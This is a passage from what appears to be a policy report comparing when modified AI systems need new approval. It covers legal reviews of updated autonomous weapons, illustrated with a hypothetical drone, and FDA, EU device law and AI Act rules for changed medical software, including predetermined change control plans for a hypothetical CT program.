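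The table shows how each trigger applies to each update. For the American senior review, it assumes that the drone originally needed senior approval because it has an automatic mode.

| Trigger | Battery patch | Retraining for snow | Lower confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, first half: altered function | No | Doubtful: the drone still recognizes armored vehicles | Doubtful, for the same reason |
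| ICRC, second half: any later modification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain: any change in use or capability | Yes: it flies for longer | Yes: new use, new capability | Yes: it finds more vehicles and makes more mistakes |
| Material change | No | Probably | Probably, once tests reveal the extra mistakes |
| Tallinn Manual: significant change | No, if its effects stay the same | Probably | Probably, once tests reveal the extra mistakes |
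| US legal review, department policy: modified weapon | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes |
| US legal review, Army rule: substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | No | Probably | Depends on whether extra mistakes count as effects |
| US senior review: substantial difference from what officials approved | No | Yes: new environment, new parameters | Uncertain |
| US testing: any change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
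| Continuing duty: Australia's lifecycle review or Common Article 1 | A short check | A new assessment | A new assessment |

The broadest triggers apply to the battery patch because flight time is a capability. A full legal review would waste time, but someone should check that four more minutes of flight do not bring villages at the edge of the desert within range.

Retraining the drone for snow plainly calls for a review before anyone uses it in snow, but retraining can also change how the drone performs in the desert, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the retrained software is tested on images of the 1,000 civilian vehicles from the original desert trial and mistakes 12 of them for armored vehicles, where the old version mistook 5. That 1.2% error rate exceeds the state's 1% limit in the only setting where the drone had passed. Forces could install the winter version only on drones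 that go north, but they would then have two approved baselines and would have to track which version each drone carried.

The lower threshold is the most worrying of the three changes, though it changes only one number. In a new desert trial, the drone finds 95% of armored vehicles, up from 90%, but mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for armored ones, up from 0.5%. If it patrols an area with 200 civilian vehicles and 10 armored ones, it will propose an average of 9.5 armored vehicles and four civilian ones as targets. The civilian share of its proposals rises from one in ten to about three in ten. An operator still confirms each target, but now has to catch an average of four mistakes per patrol instead of one.

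The manufacturer could truthfully describe this update as an adjusted setting. The missions, environments, targets and countermeasures are all the same, so the American senior review applies only if changing one number makes the drone's algorithms substantially different. That depends on what officials approved. If they approved a threshold of 0.9 and an error rate of at most 1%, the new version falls outside that approval. If they approved only "recognition software for armored vehicles", a program manager could argue that nothing important has changed.

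### Modification at the front

The war in Ukraine leaves little time for such comparisons, because each side keeps changing its weapons in response to the other's changes. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them even if a brigade workshop makes the modification. Some of these weapons may already choose their own targets. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. According to Just Security, it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

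McKee and Colclough base their argument on a scenario from a US symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tires on its tanks, the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognizing the tanks, and forces need a software update, perhaps within hours. The failure doesn't endanger civilians, because the weapons only fail to recognize tanks, but the update could endanger them if the software, having learned to accept tires as part of a tank, also accepts a truck loaded with tires. Because the tires are a new countermeasure, a strict reader of Directive 3000.09 might send the update to senior officials for two rounds of approval during the attack.

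In the Army, the legal review alone could take too long. McKee and Colclough call its central review office a single point of failure that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. They suggest that legal advisers in combat units could carry out preliminary reviews and send them up the legal chain for final approval as the weapon matured. Regional commands could take over some categories of review entirely, or the central office could set up a board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI helping to sort the requests.

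In one variant that looks especially promising for AI, headquarters would review the basic system and lawyers at the regional command would review only the modifications. Headquarters has technical staff and time that a brigade lacks, and the regional lawyers would have a much smaller job. But they would need to know what headquarters had approved. Participants at the 2023 Sydney expert meeting said, in a passage Buchan quotes, that commanders' legal advisers should know the conditions a review covered. The advisers could then tell whether a new situation called for another review or only for legal advice on an operation.

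The arrangement would also need a strict definition of a substantial modification. McKee and Colclough want the Army to decide when retraining a weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review, but they do not propose a rule. In the tire example, a reasonable rule might let regional lawyers approve the update if the retrained software made no more mistakes about civilian vehicles than the approved version. Checking this would still require test images at the front and someone able to run the test.

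On April 15, 2026, the ICRC brought together legal advisers, soldiers and technical experts in Kyiv to discuss legal review when many different people develop and modify weapons. According to HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School program on armed conflict, participants also considered how to keep reviews effective for continually updated systems.

### The order to revise Directive 3000.09

The American rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a revision, so the 2023 version, with its list of five features, is still the latest public one. The department must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so legislators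 may learn of a revision before the public does.

It is therefore too early to know whether modified weapons will still need a second senior approval. The memorandum gives no instructions on that point, but it tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and two more rounds of approval for an updated weapon are an obvious candidate for elimination. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a hasty revision and asked how the department would protect soldiers and civilians if the new directive shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force.

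The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help reviewers with one of their worst cases, in which a supplier alters a model without telling anyone. However, the official who approves the change might be a contract manager, and the White House did not require that person to inform the lawyers who reviewed the weapon.

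### The November 2026 conference

International rules on changed weapons are at least two years away. The legal news service Jurist reported that the UN conference on conventional weapons ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The conference decides by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. Delegates gave the UN expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

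Jurist's account of the outcome mentions no provision on modified systems, so any agreed rule on them would probably have to come from that drafting. Agreement will be difficult, because Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, while most participating governments think it was not made for automated targeting. If the group does produce a binding protocol, states that join it will have new legal obligations. In Buchan's view, they would then have to review their existing autonomous weapons again, even those whose software had never changed.

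## Deciding when changed medical software needs a new authorization

Under US federal regulation, the maker of a cleared medical device, including software, must submit a new 510(k) before selling a version with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or with a major change to its intended use. The maker applies this test itself, and if it decides that a change doesn't require a new 510(k), it can release the new version without telling FDA.

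The invented CT program is subject to this rule. In October 2025 a petitioner asked FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology software, including triage and notification software like the CT program, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. FDA refused on April 1, 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of postmarket monitoring, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

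### FDA's four questions

In FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the agency concedes that its staff and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. To narrow the gap, it gives makers four questions to work through in order:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker probably needs no new 510(k).
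2. Does it only return the device to the specifications of the version FDA last cleared? If so, again probably not.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared version does not already control, or require a new or changed safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use? If so, the maker probably needs one.

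A manufacturer that intends a change to significantly improve safety or effectiveness should expect to submit it regardless of the answers, because the rule covers improvements as well as harms.

Returning a device to its specifications is a much clearer idea for ordinary code than for AI. FDA's example for ordinary code is laboratory software that cut a specimen number short at a stray percent sign, although its specifications covered how to handle invalid characters. For AI, suppose the CT program's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% at a hospital whose patient mix has changed, and the maker retrains it until it reaches 90% again. Even at 90%, the retrained program may miss bleeds it used to find, so the maker would be wise not to treat the retraining as a simple repair.

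Significant harm means death, permanent impairment, or an injury that needs professional medical treatment. Software failures tend to be systematic, so makers often cannot estimate how likely they are. In those cases, FDA tells makers to judge a risk by its severity alone. A missed brain bleed can kill, so almost any change that gives the CT program a new way to miss one creates a risk severe enough to count. The remaining issue is whether the cleared version already had an effective safeguard.

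FDA looks closely at changes to safeguards. In one of its examples, a surgical robot stops if its position sensors disagree, and the maker increases the distance the instrument may travel before it stops. The maker concludes from its own analysis that the new limit is safe, but it still needs a new 510(k) for the change. If the maker only improves how the movement is calculated and keeps the old limit, it does not need a new 510(k) on these grounds.

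Most retraining falls under the fourth question. FDA gives the example of an improved algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care, which needs a new 510(k) because it changes sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that a system correctly leaves unflagged). The amount of altered code matters much less. Putting a new company logo on every screen might change many software modules without needing a submission, while a complete rewrite of a detection algorithm might need one even if the maker claims the same performance.

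A maker that decides against a new 510(k) must reconsider if routine tests then produce unexpected results. But if its risk assessment shows that a change *could* have a significant effect, it must submit a new 510(k) even if the test results are good. By contrast, the Tallinn Manual's test for cyber weapons depends on whether a change actually affects operations.

Makers also have to compare each new version with the one FDA last cleared, not with their most recent release. They assess changes separately and together, and must submit the new version to FDA once the combined effect crosses the threshold. A weapons reviewer could adopt this rule now, because it only requires someone to keep the approved version and its test results.

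### What FDA can do if it disagrees

A maker that decides not to submit a change documents it and the reasons for the decision, and must show these records to an FDA investigator on request. The 2017 guidance refers to quality rules that FDA has since replaced with rules based on the international standard ISO 13485. According to a note now attached to the companion guidance for other kinds of change, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the two sets of requirements are substantially similar overall.

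FDA may therefore learn of a change long after its release, through an inspection, a complaint or the maker's next 510(k). That 510(k) should also describe relevant earlier changes that did not need their own submission. If FDA concludes that the maker should have submitted a 510(k) for the change, the new version has been on sale illegally. The agency can send a warning letter, press for a recall, or ask a court to order that devices be seized or sales stopped. The maker of the CT program could probably reinstall the last cleared version in the meantime, if it had kept a copy and that version still worked with hospitals' other systems.

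FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* explains that a maker cannot amend an existing 510(k), so it must file a new one. The regulation in the eCFR requires data showing that the maker has considered how the change might affect safety and effectiveness. A shorter form, the Special 510(k), may be enough if the change affects neither the intended use nor the device's fundamental technology. For a Special 510(k), FDA can rely on summaries from the maker's design process. A maker does not need a new submission for a change that FDA has already authorized in a PCCP, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

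Devices with premarket approval face a stricter rule, in section 814.39 of the federal device regulations. FDA must approve a supplement before the holder of the approval makes a change that affects safety or effectiveness, and the word "significantly" does not appear. The listed examples include new indications for use and changes in performance or design specifications. The holder still decides first whether a change affects safety or effectiveness, but it must include even changes that do not in its periodic reports to FDA. The agency therefore eventually learns of changes that the maker of a cleared device could record only in its own files.

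### Significant change under EU device law

In the European Union, government-designated private organizations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker of a device in the highest-risk class needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or prescribed conditions of use. The notified body then decides whether to supplement the existing certificate or carry out a new assessment. For most lower-risk devices, notified bodies examine a sample of the technical files, and the maker must report plans for substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices.

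The term "significant change" comes from the regulation's transitional rules. These let devices certified under the older EU directives stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if they meet certain conditions, including that the maker does not significantly change their design or intended purpose. EU guidance counts a changed algorithm as significant but generally exempts security updates. After a significant change, the maker must bring the whole device under the new regulation before selling the changed version, which is a heavier consequence than in the United States.

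### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds another test for systems it classes as high-risk. The CT program would be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters including accuracy, training data and human oversight. A system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 of the Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or modifies its intended purpose.

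Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications as long as the provider, usually the maker, determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. Planned changes to a locked model can also be exempt, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes. Neither provision covers a change that the maker thinks of only after the assessment.

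These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. One reason was a shortage of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the first harmonized standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared that month and the rest were still in development. Makers therefore have no official accuracy standard for judging whether an update affects compliance.

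The Omnibus also clarifies the rules for products already on sale. If the maker lawfully sells at least one copy of the CT program before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design after that date. If it does, all the requirements apply. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this may include programs sold to public hospitals. An update that needs a few weeks of testing in July 2028 could require a complete AI Act assessment in September, so makers have a reason to rush updates out before the 2028 deadline and then leave an aging model unchanged.

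A hospital that fine-tunes the CT program on its own scans also legally becomes the provider if the result is a substantial modification, and it must then get the modified system assessed. Under the Omnibus, the original maker must give the hospital enough technical documentation for that assessment, tell it about known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. Few hospitals are equipped to take on a manufacturer's duties, so it makes sense to ask the maker for the change instead.

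These rules could still change. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can limit overlapping duties. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) goes further and would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Omnibus made that change for machinery but not for medical devices.

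### Three changes to the CT program

Suppose the maker plans three changes. A speed patch would cut the time to analyze a scan from four minutes to two. Retraining would adapt the program to a new brand of scanner. The program is approved only for adults, and the third change would extend it to children without altering any code. The original application included none of these changes. The table assumes that the AI Act's duties already apply. It also assumes that the program is in Europe's highest-risk class, which is plausible because a wrong answer could contribute to a death.

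| Test | Speed patch | New brand of scanner | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, cleared device: new 510(k)? | No, if the results stay the same and the gain has little clinical effect | Very probably | Very probably |
| US, premarket approval: supplement? | No, on the same conditions, but the maker reports it | Yes | Yes |
| EU device law: notified body's approval? | No, if it cannot affect safety or performance | Yes | Yes, perhaps with a new assessment |
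| EU device law, older devices: significant change? | Probably not | Yes: changed algorithm | Yes: wider purpose |
| AI Act: substantial modification? | No, if compliance is unaffected | Depends on whether it affects compliance | Yes: changed purpose |

Whether the speed patch needs a new 510(k) depends on how the maker saves the two minutes. In FDA's examples from laboratory testing, a maker that speeds up an analyzer by 5% by delivering samples faster needs no new 510(k), but one that gains 20% by shortening the chemical reaction does, since the results might change. The CT program could save time by fetching files faster or by examining only every second image in a scan. If skipping images lowered sensitivity from 90% to 87%, the program would miss 15 more bleeds per 10,000 scans. Faster file handling could also need a submission if the gain were large enough to matter clinically, because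 the program exists to bring urgent scans to a radiologist's attention sooner.

Retraining for the new scanner changes both the algorithm and the list of compatible equipment, and FDA includes newly stated compatibility among the changes that may need a new 510(k). Suppose the cleared version finds 80% of bleeds on the new scanners and the retrained one finds 89%, but sensitivity on the old scanners falls from 90% to 88%. Hospitals with the old equipment would miss ten more bleeds per 10,000 scans because of an update that doesn't help them. The maker has to consider those hospitals too when it decides whether to submit a new 510(k).

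Extending the program to children does not change the software, but the evidence supporting the software comes from adults. FDA lists a new patient population among the changes that may need a new 510(k), and in Europe the extension changes the intended purpose under both laws.

### Where the tests disagree

The rules differ most on improvements. Suppose retraining raises sensitivity from 90% to 94% with no extra false alarms. In the United States, the maker probably needs a new 510(k), because it intended the update to make the program significantly more effective. EU device law also requires approval, because the change affects performance. Under the AI Act, however, the maker can argue that the modification is not substantial because it doesn't affect compliance, since the program met the accuracy requirement before the update and presumably still does. This difference may matter little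 in practice, because the Omnibus makes the AI Act's requirements part of the assessment under device law, so the same notified body would often check both sets of requirements.

The American approach is safer for AI because an update can improve average performance while making results worse for some patients, and a maker that looks only for harm may not search hard enough to find it. The drawback is that makers must submit many good updates for review.

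FDA and the EU's AI Act also differ on planned changes. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, FDA expects changes under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to keep the device's intended use, though a plan may sometimes add a compatible device. Retraining for a new scanner could fit such a plan, but extending the device to children would be much harder to include. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification has no such limit. Read literally, it lets a maker avoid a second assessment for a new purpose if the first one covered the plan. A careful notified body would refuse a plan to add children without evidence from children, so the maker might as well apply for adults and children together at the start.

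### What a wrong decision costs

A maker that wrongly decides against a submission exposes patients to a change that no outsider has examined. If it releases the retrained program everywhere, the program will flag ten fewer bleeds per 10,000 scans at hospitals with the old scanners until someone notices. A radiologist still reads each scan and may catch the bleed, but the patient may wait longer for treatment. The maker may also have to withdraw a version that hospitals use routinely. In Europe, a provider that breaks its duties under the AI Act could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

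Unnecessary submissions can harm patients too. Suppose a bug makes the CT program skip 2% of scans, contrary to its specifications, and the maker has a repair that changes nothing else. Under FDA's second question, the maker could release the repair after testing it. If it instead submits a 510(k) to be safe and waits 90 days, during which hospitals scan 10,000 patients, the program will skip about ten scans that show a bleed, nine of which it would have flagged if it had analyzed them.

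## Approving future medical software changes in advance

A maker that expects to retrain its software can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the agency is approving a method for producing new versions without having seen any of them. Hospitals can then get a useful update without waiting 90 days for a new clearance, but they may install it before anyone outside the company has looked at the test results.

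### From discussion paper to statute

FDA introduced these plans in an April 2019 discussion paper on medical software that learns from data (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). FDA accepted some before any statute mentioned them, according to Al-Faruque's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026).

Congress gave advance approval of device changes a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that is consistent with an authorized plan needs neither a new 510(k) nor a premarket approval supplement. FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labeling for safe use, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended. The section covers all kinds of devices, not only those that use AI.

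Section 515C also requires another company that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan. If the CT program's sensitivity slipped from 90% to 89% under its plan, a competitor would still have to compare its product with the 90% version. This restriction ends once FDA clears the updated program in a later 510(k), because the updated version can then serve as a predicate too.

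FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023, finalized it in December 2024, and reissued it in August 2025. The reissue describes the same three-part plan, as described in *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. It also contains a flowchart and example scenarios, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The guidance is advice, so a maker may propose a different approach if it satisfies the law.

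### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. In its December 2024 text, FDA recommends that makers include a limited number of specific changes that they can test. For example, "improve accuracy over time" would be too vague, but "retrain the program for one new brand of scanner, so that it detects at least 88% of bleeds on that brand" might be specific enough.

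The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

| Component | What the protocol should contain | A question for the CT program's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How the maker will collect, label and store new data, and how it will keep test data away from developers | Do the new scans come from the kinds of patients and hospitals that will use the program? |
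| Retraining | Which parts of the software may change, why, and what will prompt retraining | Will retraining start on a fixed date, after a certain number of new scans, or when performance drifts? |
| Performance evaluation | The study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, which are results fixed before testing that an update must reach | Could a gain in sensitivity hide an unacceptable rise in false alarms? |
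| Update procedures | How the maker will install the update, inform users, revise the labeling and monitor the device afterward | Can a hospital return to the previous version? |

FDA asks the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. An update that seems harmless compared with the previous version may look worse compared with the version FDA reviewed.

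The maker also has to justify its reference standard, the method it uses to establish the correct answer for each case. For the CT program, this could be the agreed opinion of two specialists who read each scan without seeing the program's output. Some developers now use language models to grade other AI systems, which is much cheaper. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models used this way. If a maker chooses an update based on a language model's grades, the paper proposes that the maker also document an independent clinical evaluation of that update.

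The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests control the risks. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose the CT program's plan covered both a new scanner and faster processing. Each change alone might lower sensitivity by half a percentage point, but together they might lower it by two points if the faster version skipped images that the program needed to read the new scanner's scans.

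### Which changes fit

A plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a submission. FDA considers three kinds of change potentially suitable:

- better measured performance after retraining on the same type of data
- new sources of the same input, such as another make of scanner, or limited new inputs, such as the patient's age
- better performance for a group of patients that the authorization already covers

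The device should keep the same intended use and generally stay within its indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients it is for. A change that suits one device's plan may be too risky for another's.

FDA illustrates these limits with invented devices:

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitoring software | Retraining reduces false alarms, and sensitivity stays within an agreed margin | The retrained model can also predict a crisis before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this |
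| Skin-lesion software for doctors | It runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | It uses a heat-sensing camera, or the maker offers a version to patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | It finds more misplaced tubes and works with more X-ray machines | It also looks for collapsed lungs |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining improves its advice for patients with a particular disorder | The maker does the same retraining but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

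In the intensive-care example, the retrained model was better than its maker had planned. But the plan had no method for testing predictions, so FDA had never agreed on what would count as good evidence for them. The ventilator change was on the list of planned changes, but it fell outside the plan just because the measure used to judge it had changed.

### Automatic and site-specific updates

FDA will consider plans under which software updates itself, including through online learning. It regards these plans as more complex, suggests firm limits on the automatic changes, and recommends discussing the plans with the agency before applying. For example, the maker of the CT program might let the software adjust its alarm threshold within a narrow range but never change the model's parameters.

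Plans to approve changes in advance do not seem to have made self-updating medical devices common. Makers still generally lock their AI devices after authorization, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing adaptive medical AI.

A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals. The maker must state in the plan which local conditions justify a local version and how often it expects to update. The labeling should describe the version each hospital has. This matters to a radiologist who works at two hospitals and sees the same product name at both, because one version may miss bleeds that the other would flag.

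### What the maker tells users

FDA recommends that the maker tell users in the labeling that the device has an authorized plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labeling should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. The maker should leave out planned changes it has not yet made. If it claims to have made them, FDA may treat the labeling as false.

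The guidance also raises two questions without prescribing answers. One is whether users can decline an update. The other is whether the maker will run old patient data through the new version and report any clinically meaningful differences. For the CT program, rerunning last week's scans could reveal a bleed that the old version missed, perhaps in time for treatment to help.

### Failed tests and amended plans

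The protocol should commit the maker to recording any failure it cannot resolve and not releasing the update. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change*, a law firm's commentary on the guidance, that the maker may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan itself. For example, the maker of the CT program could replace a faulty disk that had corrupted a third of the test scans and repeat the test, but it could not release a retrained model that failed because it missed too many small bleeds.

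A manufacturer whose model misses its targets might train another in the same way and hope for a better result. Training usually involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce models that perform differently. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) observes that neither the American guidance nor the EU's AI Act explicitly calls for information on how often a training method would miss its targets. It proposes a "recipe card" that would state this rate in advance. The rate would help reviewers because, if half of all runs fail, a model that passes may have done so partly by luck.

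A maker that releases a failed update has deviated from its plan, and FDA can respond as it would if the maker had not filed a required 510(k). Dropping a planned change or filing an ordinary submission for it is not a deviation.

A maker generally has to file a new submission to change the plan itself, and FDA focuses its review on what is different. A Special 510(k), a shorter type of submission, may be enough to amend an existing plan if well-established methods can evaluate the amendment, but a maker cannot use one to obtain its first plan. If the maker and FDA cannot agree on a plan during review, the maker can withdraw it and FDA can authorize the device without it.

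A later submission for the device should summarize the updates the maker has already made under the plan. FDA uses the summary to understand the current version and does not intend to review those updates again.

### A plan for the CT program

Suppose the maker of the CT program seeks a plan for retraining it on the new brand of scanner, where it finds only 80% of bleeds. A real plan would be far longer, but its main commitments might look like this:

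| Part of the plan | The maker's commitments |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model for the new brand. The program remains for adults only and still flags suspected brain bleeds. Engineers release one version to all hospitals. |
| Protocol: data management | Collect consecutive adult scans at ten hospitals, six for training and four for testing. Two specialists label each scan and a third settles disagreements. A separate team holds the test scans. |
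| Protocol: retraining | Start from the authorized model after collecting 5,000 training scans from the new brand. Include scans from existing brands in the training. Keep the model's structure and the alarm threshold the same. |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | On the new brand, reach at least 88% sensitivity and 94% specificity. On existing brands, lose no more than one percentage point of either, compared with the authorized version. Report results by age, sex and size of bleed. |
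| Protocol: update procedures | Announce the update on screen and by letter, with the new test results. Keep the old version available. Compare the program's flags with radiologists' reports every month. |
| Impact assessment | Expected benefit: fewer missed bleeds on the new brand. Main risk: more missed bleeds on existing brands. Safeguard: the one-point limit. |

The plan would also need to specify the number of test scans, because a sensitivity measured on 50 scans with bleeds could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

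The retraining in the earlier example raised sensitivity to 89% on the new brand but lowered it from 90% to 88% on existing scanners. Under this plan, the maker could not release that version, because sensitivity on existing scanners fell by more than one percentage point. A test that pooled equal numbers of bleeds from old and new scanners would have shown only an improvement, from 85% to 88.5%.

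The maker could try again after adding more scans from existing scanner brands to the training data. It could not send the failed version only to hospitals with the new scanner, because the plan requires one version for everyone. A different plan could have allowed that, with a rule for hospitals that own scanners from both the new brand and an existing one.

Since the program is already on sale without a plan, its maker would have to add one through a full 510(k). Adding a plan saves little time if the maker expects to support only one new scanner. It makes more sense if the maker has to file a 510(k) anyway, or if the plan covers several brands whose images meet a stated specification.

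### Why children fall outside the plan

Extending the CT program to children would change its indications for use, and FDA believes it would be difficult to judge most such changes in advance. In one of FDA's examples, the maker of an imaging system needs a new submission because it wants to use data from patients outside the intended population.

For the new scanner, the patients and the disease are the same, and reviewers can decide beforehand what would count as a good result. Extending the software to children raises questions that the adult application didn't address. Infants' brains look different from adults' on a CT scan, the causes of bleeding differ, and an accuracy target that suits adults may not suit newborns. The maker could list children in the description of modifications, but FDA would have little basis for approving the rest of the plan.

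If FDA had originally authorized the program for all ages, the maker could propose a plan to improve its performance in children as more of their scans became available, because children would already be part of the approved population.

### How many devices have plans?

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, though published counts differ. According to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues' *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorized from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) authorized in 2024, and 15 of the 28 plans were for radiology devices.

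A third audit, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, covers authorizations through April 2026. It counted 170 devices with plans, some of which do not use AI. Thirty-four of the 170 were radiology AI devices, and FDA cleared 22 of those in 2025.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If 28 of the 43 plans date from 2024, only 15 are left for 2023 and 2025 together, but the third audit found 22 in radiology alone in 2025. The audits may have counted devices or plans differently. FDA's records are also inconsistent. In 9 of the 34 cases in the radiology audit, its public database disagreed with the summary of the individual device.

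Most of the planned changes to those 34 devices involved retraining on new data, extending compatibility to more equipment, or improving the algorithm. All three resemble the examples in FDA's guidance.

The maker of Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, has updated it under a plan. FDA authorized the device and its plan together through the De Novo route (DEN220040). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the update and its tests. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The maker also had to show that, in subgroups of patients, the new version was non-inferior to the previous one, meaning worse by no more than an agreed margin. Without the subgroup test,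 an update could have met the overall targets while becoming much less reliable for some groups, such as older patients.

### How much of each plan is public

The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance an update must reach and how users will learn of it. Makers can withhold trade secrets. Eglovitch reports that Dabek and colleagues found a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a notification plan for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Information on all four was available for 72%.

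The radiology audit is less encouraging. It scored each device's public documentation on an eight-point scale based on FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from zero to eight and averaged five. The public summaries did not describe continuous performance monitoring or say how much drift would prompt retraining. The full plans may include these details, but only FDA and the makers can read them.

Among plans that explained how users would hear about changes, 70% used revised labeling or instructions, 33% a notice in the software, and 30% direct correspondence. A busy radiologist is more likely to notice a message on the screen than a revised paragraph in a manual.

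### Advance approval in other countries

In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published five joint principles for predetermined change control plans. A plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. The MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* presents the principles as a way to keep the three countries' approaches aligned. A maker can get advance approval only where a country's own rules permit it, because the principles are not law.

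Health Canada went further than the principles in its 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices, which lets makers include a change plan in a license application. Japan has had a comparable scheme, called IDATEN, since 2020. The regulator confirms a maker's change plan, and the maker notifies the regulator when making a planned change. That notice is a useful addition to the approach in the United States, where the maker of a cleared device can record a planned change in its own files without telling FDA. South Korea placed medical software under a separate Digital Medical Products Act in January 2025, so its regulator can set rules for software without changing those for other devices.

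These approaches may become more alike. In August 2026 IMDRF, the international regulators' forum, published a final document on how regulators can adopt such plans for software. According to Al-Faruque, the document lists five principles very close to the 2023 ones, and its plans have the same three parts as an American plan. IMDRF would limit plans to changes within the original intended use. It expects most revisions of a plan to need a new authorization, though some countries may allow minor revisions without one. A company that sells the CT program in five countries may therefore still need five versions of its plan.

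The European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to EU device law in December 2025, and legislators are still considering it. The AI Act already exempts planned changes from a second assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail a maker must give about them. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's proposal in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, but want guidance on how to use the plans and what should happen when a change falls outside one.

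### Are plans too narrow?

Freyer and colleagues object that a plan covers only changes a maker can foresee when applying, and makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee many. A diagnostic model that keeps learning from new cases, or a system that searches a constantly updated medical database, may change in ways nobody could list beforehand. They add that American experience shows a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. Two trade associations also criticized the limits in FDA's August 2024 draft guidance for devices of all types, according to McCarty's *Industry dismayed by limits in FDA’s draft guidance for PCCPs* (2024).

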